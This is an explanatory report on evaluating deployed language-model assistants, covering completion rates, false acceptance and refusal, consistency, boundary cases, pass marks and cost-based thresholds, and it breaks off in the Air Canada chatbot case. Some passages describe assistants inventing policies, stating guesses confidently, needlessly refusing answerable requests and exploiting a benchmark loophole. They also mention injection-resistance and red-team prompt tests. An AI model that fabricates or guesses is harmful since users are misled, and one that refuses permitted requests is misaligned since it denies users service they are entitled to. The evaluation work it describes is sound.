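# Metrics for judging deployed language model applications: task completion, refusals, consistency and boundary behaviour

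## The four metrics and what each one catches

Teams commonly use four metrics to judge whether an assistant built on a large language model does its job well enough, both before release and at intervals afterwards. The task completion rate is the share of requests on which users get what they came for. Refusal calibration is how closely the assistant's refusals match the requests it ought to refuse. Consistency is how reliably it gives the same answer to the same question, however often people ask it and however they word it. Boundary behaviour is what the assistant does with requests at the edge of its remit. Rotascale's *5 Evals Every Production LLM Needs*, a vendor's guide for teams about to release an assistant, lists all four alongside resistance to deliberate attack, and gives target figures for most of them.

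The four metrics apply to the whole application as users meet it, including the language model and its instructions, documents, tools and filters. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about agents, which are models that act through tools over several steps. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the software around it together.

### Why a benchmark score does not settle it

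Public benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, often in mathematics, programming or professional exams, that developers use to compare models. They rank models in general, and a general ranking can be wrong for a particular job. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in conversations with simulated users in five fields. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat Google's Gemini 3.8 in health (61.0 against 45.7 out of 100), coding, mathematics and finance. But in customer service Gemini 3.8 scored 94.1, the highest of all 20 models, and Fable 5.1 scored 87.7. A company choosing a support assistant by the average over the five fields would have ranked Fable second and Gemini eighth.

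A high benchmark score is a fair reason to shortlist a model, because strong models tend to do well everywhere. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that any two benchmarks will correlate for this reason, but it cites research in which high scores on medical exam questions failed to predict performance on real clinical records. Part of the problem is the tests themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found widespread weaknesses in how well they measure what they are meant to measure, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) attributes part of the scores to memorised questions and answers.

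A benchmark also leaves out every part of the application except the model. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added some general-purpose rules to the instructions of Qwen 2.5, a small open model answering questions from supplied documents. The number of test cases it passed fell from 26 out of 30 to 9, although the model itself had not changed. Thirty cases is a small sample, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance. At the consultancy EPAM, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, tried one configuration change on three deployments of an application that sorts users' requests by intent. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on the first, fell by 3.4 on the second and stayed the same on the third. The only way to learn how such a change affects an application is to test that application.

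### A shop's support assistant

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant for orders, returns and deliveries. It can look up an order, read the shop's returns policy and delivery terms, change an address, issue a refund, and pass a conversation to a member of staff (a handover). Anything else is outside its remit. Even this modest job can require many systems and tools. The retail part of a test environment built at Microsoft, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), has 11 back-office systems, 17 tools that read records, 16 that change them, and a 945-word policy.

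To measure the assistant, the shop needs a test set, a fixed collection of requests that each have a stated standard for success. A model judge or an end-state check can then compare each result with its standard. A model judge is a second language model that grades the reply against written criteria, and an end-state check is a program that inspects the records after the conversation. For a refund, the check that Li and colleagues describe confirms that the order is in the right state, that the refund exists, and that no record for any other customer or item has changed. The records matter because, as Anthropic's guide explains, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

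### Task completion

The task completion rate is a fraction over the requests that belong to the assistant's job:

task completion rate = requests within the remit on which the assistant met the user's need ÷ all requests within the remit

The typical task completion failure is easy to miss on a quick read. For example, a customer asks where a parcel is. The assistant thanks them for their patience, explains that deliveries normally take three to five working days, and wishes them a pleasant afternoon. Nothing in the reply is false, but the customer still does not know where the parcel is. The other three metrics would not reveal this failure, because the assistant was right to answer, may well give the same reply every time, and was handling a request well within its remit. Rotascale uses nearly the same example to distinguish producing a response from accomplishing what the user needed.

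A completion rate can change a lot depending on how strictly a team defines success. In the customer-service tasks of Deng and colleagues, a conversation counts as complete only if the assistant reached the correct decision under the policy, made every required look-up beforehand, took actions that match the decision, verified identity where necessary, and closed or escalated the case as the policy requires. The model GLM 5.3 Flash made the right decision in 92.4% of conversations but completed 56.3%. Most of that gap came from skipped look-ups. Across the models tested, the skipped look-up was nearly always one that did not affect the answer, such as the customer's membership level, so many of those customers probably still heard the correct decision. Which figure better describes the assistant depends on whether the business needs the skipped look-ups, for instance for an audit, and it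 should decide that before measuring completion.

An overall rate can also hide a bad result on one kind of request. Rotascale warns that 90% overall might conceal 40% on the most important type. For example, if returns make up a tenth of a shop's requests and the assistant completes 40% of them, it can still reach 90% overall by completing just under 96% of the rest. The shop will see the problem if it reports orders, returns and deliveries separately.

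Grynets and colleagues add two precautions, both learned from their own mistakes. They write out in words the denominator of every score they record, a rule they tightened after a blank string was accepted as a valid entry. They also score an agent that does nothing, because in their work on moving databases between systems, an empty migration had outscored the real agent on every headline metric they had published up to then. The shop could have the same problem. When the right outcome is to leave the records alone, as with a refund the policy forbids, an end-state check will pass an assistant that never does anything.

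### False acceptance and false refusal

Refusal calibration needs two rates because an assistant can decline a request it should answer or answer one it should decline.

| | Assistant answers | Assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Should answer** | answer given (A) | false refusal (B) |
| **Should decline** | false acceptance (C) | correct refusal (D) |

false acceptance rate = C ÷ (C + D)

false refusal rate = B ÷ (A + B)

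The false acceptance rate covers only requests the assistant should decline, and the false refusal rate only those it should answer, so their sum has no meaning and neither is a share of all traffic. Biometric identity checks use the same pair. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the *false accept rate (FAR)* as the proportion of wrongful identity claims that a system confirms, and the *false reject rate* as the proportion of truthful claims that it denies. For assistants that answer from documents, *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division, with a false refusal rate and a "missed refusal" rate.

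The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are best avoided here because writers use them for opposite errors. Commey calls the refusal of a harmless request a false positive. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) treats "answered" as the positive class, so its false positive is an answer to a question the system should have declined.

False acceptance catches invented policies. Suppose a customer asks how to return a lamp bought from a partner seller on the shop's site. The shop's documents don't mention partner sellers, but the assistant replies that such items can be returned within 30 days with free postage. A test set for task completion is unlikely to include this request, because its author would write questions that the shop has answers to. Even if the request were included, a model judge that hadn't been given the policy might well pass the reply because it is clear and complete.

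Cell A in the table means only that the assistant was right to attempt the task. The polite reply about the parcel belongs in that cell, so good refusal figures are weak evidence of good answers. But a false refusal counts against the assistant twice, in cell B and as a task it did not complete.

The shop needs to decide separately how to score requests for refunds that its policy forbids. A refund request made two months too late is within the assistant's remit, but the assistant must still decline to pay. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench as dividing its tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act, and counting success on either as a pass. The shop can do the same by requiring a clear denial with the reason, so that the case can count as both a completed task and a correct refusal. Published completion rates often combine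 the two kinds of success in this way.

### What 5% means in traffic

Because the false acceptance rate covers one row of the table, it does not reveal how many bad answers go out. For that a team also needs to know how much of its traffic falls in the row:

bad answers = total requests × share to decline × false acceptance rate

Suppose the shop receives 100,000 requests a month and both of its error rates are 5%.

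| Share to decline | Requests to decline | False acceptances | Requests to answer | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 100 | 98,000 | 4,900 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 1,500 | 70,000 | 3,500 |

The same 5% means 100 bad answers in one case and 1,500 in the other. In Commey's illustrative mix for a support application, 5% of queries are off-topic, which would give 250 bad answers if those were the only queries the assistant should decline. A share of 30% is high for a shop, but the share depends heavily on what users believe the assistant can do. For example, *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) studied a chatbot for engineers at a large demonstration network. It found that the engineers from equipment vendors, who had received no detailed explanation of the tool, tended to ask it for things it could not do. One asked for a device's product name based on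 its hostname, but the chatbot had no data linking the two. Another asked it to check whether an IP address was reachable.

A limit that doesn't state its denominator can be worthless. If the shop where 2% of requests should be declined reads "under 5%" as a share of all requests, an assistant that never declines anything will pass. Its 2,000 bad answers are only 2% of traffic, but its false acceptance rate is 100%. Plain accuracy over the whole table has the same weakness. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, a system that answers every question makes the right choice between answering and refusing on 608 of 736 items (82.6%), because those 608 are answerable.

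Random sampling of traffic is an inefficient way to estimate the rate when few requests belong in the lower row. Five hundred requests from the 2% shop would contain about ten that it should decline. Rotascale therefore recommends a separate test set for each row, and Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. The team can then apply the rates to the mix of requests it receives.

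### Declining for want of scope or knowledge, and refusing danger

An assistant may decline a request because it falls outside its job, because it lacks the information or tools, or because complying would be dangerous or abusive. Commey groups all of these under refusal correctness, while Muhamed and colleagues distinguish selective refusal, which is due to missing or faulty information, from compliance refusal. A customer who asks the shop's assistant about partner sellers has done nothing wrong and needs to be referred to someone who knows. If someone asks which of the shop's cleaning products produce a toxic gas when mixed, the assistant should refuse because answering could be dangerous. Carrying out a dangerous or abusive request, called harmful compliance, is a separate failure from answering outside the remit and needs its own rate.

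Pooling dangerous requests with questions beyond an assistant's documents can make the assistant look better than it is. If an assistant refuses all 80 dangerous requests in a test set but answers 10 of the 20 questions beyond its documents, its pooled false acceptance rate is 10%, while its rate on the questions beyond its documents is 50%. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a mixed test of this kind for a Portuguese public-service chatbot, with a single test for "not answering" that covers out-of-domain questions together with discourteous, unethical and illegal ones.

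A help desk for scientists who deposit protein structures declines to answer some messages for reasons unrelated to danger. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a filter that first turns away off-topic messages, such as sales pitches and job applications. If a message passes the filter but the documentation does not cover it, the system tells the user so and directs them to other resources or to a person.

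"Refusal calibration" refers only to the two error rates. In statistics, a system is calibrated if the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues also measured this kind of calibration. Models expressed the highest possible confidence in more than 73% of their predictions but were right in 40 to 69% of cases. An assistant can be poorly calibrated in the statistical sense and still decline the right requests, for example because a separate filter decides which ones to refuse.

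### Consistency

Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, reserve the word consistency for stable output when the same task runs again, and file stability under changed wording under robustness. Both properties matter to a customer, and both need names:

repeat consistency = requests with the same outcome on every run ÷ all requests run more than once

rewording consistency = groups of equivalent wordings that all get equivalent answers ÷ all groups

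Repeating tests matters because, as Commey notes, a language model can produce different text from the same input, even at the settings meant to prevent this. A stricter metric, pass^k, counts a success only when all k attempts succeed.

To test rewording, Rotascale suggests writing three to five variations of each core test case: formal and casual, with and without typing errors, as a question and as a statement. In the shop, the assistant answers "May I return headphones once I have opened the box?" by saying that returns are open for 30 days. It answers "opened my headphones, want to send them back" by saying that hygiene rules exclude opened headphones. One of the two customers has received wrong information. A completion test with only the formal wording may record a success, and the assistant should answer both customers, so only comparing the two replies exposes the fault. The tester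 doesn't need to know the shop's rule to compare them, so this metric is useful where nobody has yet written down the correct answers.

The consistency score depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose four of five wordings of a question get one answer and the fifth gets another. The formula above counts whole groups, so this case scores zero. Counting pairs of wordings gives 60%, because 6 of the 10 pairs agree. Counting the replies that match the most common one gives 80%. The measure in Rotascale's guide is how often equivalent questions get equivalent answers, but the guide doesn't specify which count to use, so two teams could report very different figures for the same assistant.

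### Boundary behaviour

Some requests do not fit neatly into either row of the refusal table. Rotascale sorts them by the kind of edge involved: scope, policy, ability or knowledge. In the shop, a scope case is a customer asking which of two kettles is quieter, which is close to the assistant's job but not part of it. A policy case is a return that arrives a day late because the courier lost the parcel for a week. An ability case is a request to refund three orders split over two cards, which the tools may or may not be able to do. In a knowledge case, the assistant has only part of the information.

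boundary rate = boundary cases the assistant handles acceptably ÷ all boundary cases in the test set

The warranty question is a case of partial knowledge. The shop's documents cover repair of manufacturing faults for two years but don't mention goods that a customer has opened up. A customer replaced the plug on a kettle, the heating element failed after 14 months, and the customer asks whether the warranty applies. The assistant says yes, send it in. The documents support only part of this answer, and the rest is a guess stated in the same tone. A judge that looks for the two-year promise would mark the task complete. The refusal table helps little, because a flat refusal would also be wrong. If the assistant says yes every time, its consistency is perfect. Its fault is that it didn't indicate where its information ran out, and a test has to check for that specifically. Acceptable replies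 could include a partial answer or a handover.

Muhamed and colleagues produce such cases systematically by altering answerable questions to three degrees. A competent system should still answer after the slightest change. The middle one removes enough that the system should refuse, and the strongest introduces a severe defect, often a paradox.

Unlike the other rates, the boundary rate is calculated over cases the team invents. Nobody can say what share of customers a score of 80% represents, and adding a few easy cases will raise it. Anthropic's guide suggests that a good test case is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Two of the shop's managers might well disagree about the kettle, and they would have to agree on a verdict before the assistant's reply could be scored.

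## The case for fixed numerical targets

Once the shop's managers agree on what counts as a good reply, they can agree on how many bad ones they will accept. A target is a number that a metric must reach before release or during use. The simplest way to use the four metrics is to set a target for each, write the targets on a single page before testing starts, and hold the assistant back if it misses any of them. Most of the benefits come from agreeing on a figure early, so a team can defend this practice without believing that a figure such as 90% is exactly right.

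### Why agree on the pass mark first

To set a numerical target, a team has to decide what it is counting. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, written for developers who build on its models, advises them to replace "good performance" with something as specific as "accurate sentiment classification". QAwerk's *LLM Evaluation Metrics*, a software testing firm's guide, warns that a team without written criteria will argue about whether a half-booked trip counts as a success. The shop would have the same argument about look-ups. One model tested by Deng and colleagues would meet a 90% target if it were scored only on making the right decision, but would fail badly if skipped look-ups counted against it, so the team has to fix the definition along with the number.

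Setting a target before testing also keeps the result from influencing the standard. Suppose the shop completes 86% of returns requests in its final test, with the launch announced for Monday. Without a target, the shop will probably accept 86%, and it might have accepted 82% too. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends setting thresholds before testing to prevent "moving goalposts". For AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, *Article 9* of the AI Act legally requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

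IMDA lets a team change a threshold after testing if it has a proper justification. The shop could reasonably lower its threshold for returns from 90% to 85% if it had since arranged for staff to confirm every refund, because they would catch some of the errors, but not just to meet its launch date.

The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, held to its accuracy standard even though other results were encouraging. *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of users in a late 2023 test found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. A team that chose its standard after seeing those figures could have used them to justify a release. But the answers fell short of "the highest level of accuracy demanded for a site like GOV.UK", and the team kept changing and testing the system. In later pilots,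 it scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced the public launch in May 2026. The team described its standard in words, so this example is better evidence for keeping to a standard than for setting it at any particular percentage.

Fixed targets also make releases comparable, as long as the test set and the judge stay the same. QAwerk recommends approving a change to an application only if every metric still meets its threshold and none has fallen by more than 0.03 (three percentage points) from the last approved version. If a new set of instructions lowers the shop's completion rate from 96% to 92%, the assistant still meets a 90% target, but the four-point drop blocks the release.

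Finally, a fixed target lets people who can't assess the tests themselves check the result. The shop's head of customer service may have no time to read 500 conversations and no way to tell whether a model judge is any good, but can still see that a score of 87% misses a target of 90%. A written pass mark also helps engineers who want to delay a launch, because it is easier to defend than a general feeling that the assistant isn't ready.

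A team that sets a fixed target may commit itself to a faulty test. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result. The remedy is to correct the case and rerun it on every version being compared. Lowering the pass mark to allow for faulty cases would also let real failures through.

### Rotascale's scorecard

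Rotascale ends its guide with a table of targets. For the four metrics they are:

| Metric | Target |
|---|---|
| Task completion | 90% or more on core tasks |
| Refusal calibration | under 5% false acceptance |
| Consistency | 95% or more |
| Boundary behaviour | "appropriate hedging" |

The undated page gives no derivation for any of these figures. The closest it comes is a remark that users will complain if consistency falls below 95%. Rotascale limits false acceptances but not false refusals because it regards the former as dangerous and the latter as annoying. That is a reason to be stricter about false acceptances, but it doesn't explain why the limit is 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

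The lack of a limit on false refusals matters less because they also count as uncompleted tasks, so a 90% completion rate allows at most 10% of core requests to be falsely refused. The targets need to be applied together, since an assistant that declined everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero and perfect consistency, and would fail only the completion target.

Rotascale warns that a 90% average can hide 40% on the most important type of task, and this warning applies to its own completion target. "90% or more on core tasks" could mean the average over all core tasks or the rate on each, and only the second would protect the shop's returns customers.

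The scorecard has no number for boundary cases, so a non-specialist has nothing to check. Rotascale looks at whether the assistant recognises that a case is uncertain, hedges, and asks for clarification when it needs to. Omitting the number is defensible because a boundary rate depends so much on which cases are chosen, but the scorecard then needs to define "appropriate".

### Anthropic's criteria and QAwerk's two tiers

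Anthropic's guidance focuses more on how to write a target than on where to set it. It recommends specific, measurable, achievable and relevant criteria. Its example of a bad safety criterion is "safe outputs". The good version is that the developer's content filter flags fewer than 0.1% of outputs for toxicity in 10,000 trials, or at most nine. This target specifies what to count, how many trials to run and which instrument does the counting. Rotascale's "under 5% false acceptance" specifies only what to count, omitting the instrument and the number of cases, which affects how much a pass proves.

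The percentages in Anthropic's examples are illustrations. A second example, for a program that classifies the sentiment of 10,000 Twitter posts, requires 99.5% of outputs to be non-toxic, which allows up to 50 toxic outputs, more than five times as many as the first example allows. It also requires 90% of errors to be inconvenient rather than egregious, and 95% of responses to arrive within 200 milliseconds.

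Anthropic suggests basing targets on industry benchmarks, earlier experiments, AI research or expert knowledge, and warns against setting them higher than current frontier models can reach. Most of these sources show what is achievable but not whether it is good enough, and for some jobs the best achievable rate may still be too low.

QAwerk gives actual levels and varies them by risk. Its general tier is for internal tools, and for assistants that serve customers when someone is still in a position to notice an error. Its high-stakes tier covers legal, medical, financial and compliance products, and any application whose users act on an answer without checking it. Some of its thresholds are:

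| Metric | General | High-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion, single-step | 90% | 95% |
| Task completion, multi-step | 70% | 85% |
| Answers containing a false claim | 5% or fewer | 1% or fewer |
| Correct tool calls | 90% | 95% |
| Resistance to injected instructions | 100% | 100% |

QAwerk's list of 17 metrics includes only one of this report's four, task completion, and has no threshold for false acceptance or consistency. The QAwerk and Rotascale guides can also disagree where they overlap. An assistant that completes 75% of its multi-step tasks passes QAwerk's general tier but, if those are core tasks, falls 15 points short of Rotascale's target.

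The tiers make the role of risk explicit. In one of QAwerk's examples, an assistant answers 200 questions about a company's leave policy and gives the wrong number of days in nine of them. Its 4.5% error rate passes in the general tier and fails in the high-stakes one. But a team still has to choose the tier, and QAwerk's guidance can support either choice. It lists customer support chatbots as typically general, but it also defines an application as high-stakes if users act on its answers without checking them. A customer who reads in a shop's chatbot that opened headphones are returnable will probably post them back without checking. For multi-step tasks, the shop would tolerate 30 failures in 100 under the general tier and 15 under the high-stakes one.

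QAwerk sells evaluation services for language model applications, and its guide invites readers to hire the firm. Rotascale is also a commercial vendor, and Anthropic sells the models. Companies that sell testing benefit when readers conclude they need a pass mark. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want a derivation, and neither QAwerk's guide nor Rotascale's contains one.

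### Numbers in standards, procurement and insurance

A Chinese national standard, in force since November 2025, sets figures very close to Rotascale's. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) requires that at least 90% of sampled outputs be free of 31 listed risks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of those it should answer. Testers check refusals by hand on at least 300 questions of each kind, so a model can answer up to 15 of 300 questions it should refuse and still pass.

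The standard presents these levels as expected results, without arguing for them. They also measure something different from Rotascale's figures. The questions that a model should refuse cover risks such as inciting subversion of state power, promoting terrorism and discrimination, so this is a test for harmful compliance in a broad, partly political sense. The shop's assistant could pass it and still invent a returns policy for partner sellers. The similarity between the two sets of figures therefore doesn't support Rotascale's.

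The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify the level. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the technical standard now being drafted to cover procedure and let providers choose the acceptable error. They argue that uniform thresholds "cannot work" across such different uses. A proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, also covers method. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make test results reproducible and comparable. This would help a buyer compare two assistants but not decide whether either is good enough.

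US federal procurement has so far produced principles and a draft contract clause. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) summarises a White House budget office memo that requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. None of these requirements has a numerical rate attached. Password Protected's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes the draft clause, from the main federal purchasing agency, which would govern performance standards, among other things. The clause was still a proposal in August, when the agency received the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

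The Singapore kit does give reasons for a numerical threshold. Litmus, a testing service for government agencies, sends a chatbot 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies. By default, it requires 95% of the replies to be safe, which allows up to 80 unsafe ones. IMDA explains that most users are benign, that a few are skilled and motivated, and that no application can withstand every creative attack. These are good reasons to accept less than 100%, but they would justify 93% or 97% equally well. IMDA adds that a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as an answer that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

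Insurers have begun tying payouts to numerical performance levels. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reposted Financial Times article, describes a policy underwritten at Lloyd's of London that could pay out if a chatbot's rate of correct information fell from 95% to 85%. The policy does not cover a mistake alone; the assistant's performance must have fallen below initial expectations. Michael Giuliano of McGill and Partners likened the cover to a performance guarantee, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk professionals. Some vendors of support assistants similarly guarantee a resolution rate.

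The 95% in the insurance example is the chatbot's initial performance level. Insurers turn away systems they consider too prone to breakdown, but the policy covers deterioration from that level and does not certify that 95% is adequate. Armilla also has an interest in the measurement, since Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* lists independent model evaluation among its areas of expertise. Still, the arrangement shows that a level fixed in advance can settle a practical question, in this case who pays.

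### Starting points, by task and by risk

Defenders of fixed targets concede that the published numbers are not universal. QAwerk calls its thresholds starting points and advises teams to have people label 50 to 100 examples, then move each threshold to the score that separates good answers from bad ones on their own data. IMDA says that one baseline cannot apply to all applications. For a new kind of application, it suggests setting the threshold after a quick trial on part of the test set. Both procedures are compatible with a fixed target, as long as the team sets the number before the test that decides the release.

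IMDA also suggests comparing the application with similar products, with its own previous version, or with the people who did the job before. For the comparison with people, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the standard should be the average person or the best one, and whether the system has to match people on every metric or only on some. They also point out that the right level of performance depends on the system's role. For example, they say a skin cancer detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups has to outperform the dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may not need to be as good.

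Some failures call for a target of zero. IMDA recommends "hard gates" for severe or irreversible harm, and QAwerk allows no wrong tool calls on payments, deletions or outgoing emails, whatever the average. In one of QAwerk's examples, a refund agent gets 93% of its tool calls right, which is enough for the general tier, but it refunds the whole order instead of one item in 2 of 60 cases, so the release fails. The shop following this advice would have several task completion targets on its scorecard, perhaps 90% for delivery questions, a higher figure for returns, and zero refunds of the wrong amount.

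## The case for setting targets from the cost of each mistake

Setting stricter targets for riskier tasks ranks the shop's mistakes by severity but doesn't assign a cost to any of them. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, starts with those costs. On this view, a limit such as "under 5% false acceptance" is meaningless until the team has stated the costs of a wrong answer and of a needless refusal. The team can then set the limit largely by arithmetic.

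The approach is older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) is about pattern recognition systems that can classify an input or reject it as too uncertain. Chow gave an optimum rule for choosing between the two and described how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of the problem, in which the aim is to minimise expected loss.

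### When an answer is worth the risk

Give a right answer a value of 1, declining a value of 0, and a wrong answer a cost of c. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average value of giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

Answering beats declining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p × (1 + c) > c, so the assistant should answer only when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
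|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The right-hand column gives the answer threshold. When c is 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, so the assistant should give it. At 70% the value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should decline. The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio that a chosen threshold implies. A manager who wants the assistant to answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right is treating a wrong answer as 19 times as bad as a right answer is good, and may disagree with that ratio once they see it.

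Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, applied the rule to a public collection of 47,837 IT support tickets, each belonging in one of eight queues. Sending a ticket to the right queue cost 0, passing it to a person cost 1, and sending it to the wrong queue cost 5. Compared with using a person, a right guess saves 1 and a wrong one loses 4, so the threshold is 80%. The main test used a conventional text classifier trained on past tickets. Routing every ticket automatically cost 0.763 per ticket. Using a threshold chosen on a separate set of tickets reduced the cost to 0.472 and the share of tickets sent to the wrong queue from 15.3% to 3.5%.

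The classifier still routed 70.5% of the tickets itself, and 95.0% of those went to the right queue. That average is well above 80% because the threshold is the minimum certainty for routing a ticket, and most of the routed tickets exceed it. A team that wants 95% of its answers to be right therefore doesn't need a 95% threshold, which would make the assistant decline many requests it would probably have got right.

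Declining sometimes has a cost, though the rule assumes it has none. A customer whose answerable question gets no answer may have to phone the shop. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a refusal its own cost, r, which changes the threshold for answerable questions to (c − r) ÷ (1 + c). If c is 3 and r is 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

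Most tests of language models set c at 0, usually by default. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade each response as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Under that grading the threshold is 0%, and guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which a blank always scores zero and a wild guess might score.

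The proof covers only the scoring. Kalai and colleagues also argue that models keep making things up because developers select and tune them on these scores, which is plausible but harder to establish. It is easier to show that the scores distort rankings. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives the example of a test of short factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

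In the same article, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and gives its answer only if the two versions agree. With GPT-5, the safeguard cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Together, the two measures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%.

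A task completion rate has the same weakness as accuracy. If a customer asks a question that the shop's assistant should be able to answer but can't, an honest handover and an invented policy both count as one uncompleted task, so guessing can only raise the rate. The shop can correct this by subtracting c for each wrong answer when it compares two versions of its assistant.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each test's instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it declines. For a threshold t, the penalty is t ÷ (1 − t). (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3, the value used in *Nature*.) They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That is a fair point about a public benchmark, but a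 shop has one application and knows its customers, so it is much better placed to estimate the harm.

### From costs to a target

To judge a whole system, a team needs the average cost over all the requests it receives:

expected cost per request = (share that should be declined × false acceptance rate × cost of a false acceptance) + (share that should be answered × false refusal rate × cost of a false refusal)

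Suppose 10% of the shop's requests should be declined and a false refusal costs 1. The shop is choosing between two systems. System A has a false acceptance rate of 4% and a false refusal rate of 60%. System B has rates of 15% and 5%. Only A meets the 5% limit on false acceptances. If a false acceptance costs 20, the expected costs are:

A: (0.10 × 0.04 × 20) + (0.90 × 0.60 × 1) = 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62

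B: (0.10 × 0.15 × 20) + (0.90 × 0.05 × 1) = 0.30 + 0.045 = 0.345

B costs little more than half as much as A, although its false acceptance rate is three times the limit. The order depends on the cost of a false acceptance:

| Cost of a false acceptance | System A | System B | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.345 | 0.90 |
| 45 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 1.545 | 0.90 |

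The two systems cost the same when a bad answer costs 45 times as much as a needless refusal, and A is cheaper when the ratio is higher. Out of 100,000 requests, A gives 400 answers that it should have withheld, and B gives 1,500. But A also turns away 54,000 customers it should have helped, while B turns away 4,500. Choosing A therefore avoids 1,100 bad answers but adds 49,500 needless refusals, or 45 for each bad answer avoided.

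Above a cost of 90, declining every request costs less than using either system, so the shop should have its staff serve customers instead. The cost method can therefore stop a release, as a fixed target can, and may stop a system that passes the usual limit.

The switching point also depends on the share of requests that should be declined. If that share is 2%, A is better only when a false acceptance costs more than 245, but at 30% A is better from about 12. A single limit on false acceptances therefore can't suit all three shops, even if they agree on the cost of every mistake.

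The same formula can produce a target. Suppose the shop's present assistant costs 0.2 per request, and the shop will replace it only with a cheaper one. A new version has a false refusal rate of 5%, which adds 0.045 to the cost per request and leaves 0.155 for false acceptances. If each false acceptance costs 20, the new version's false acceptance rate must be below 7.75%. If each costs 100, the rate must be below 1.55%. The popular figure of 5% would be the correct limit only if a false acceptance cost 31 times as much as a false refusal.

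The formula leaves out wrong answers to questions that the assistant was right to attempt. Including them requires a third term, which multiplies the share of requests that should be answered by the rate of wrong answers and by their cost. The formula also uses one average cost for all false acceptances, so a shop whose mistakes range from a wrong delivery date to an unauthorised refund should calculate the cost of each kind separately and add the results.

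### What one wrong answer cost Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline would not pay.

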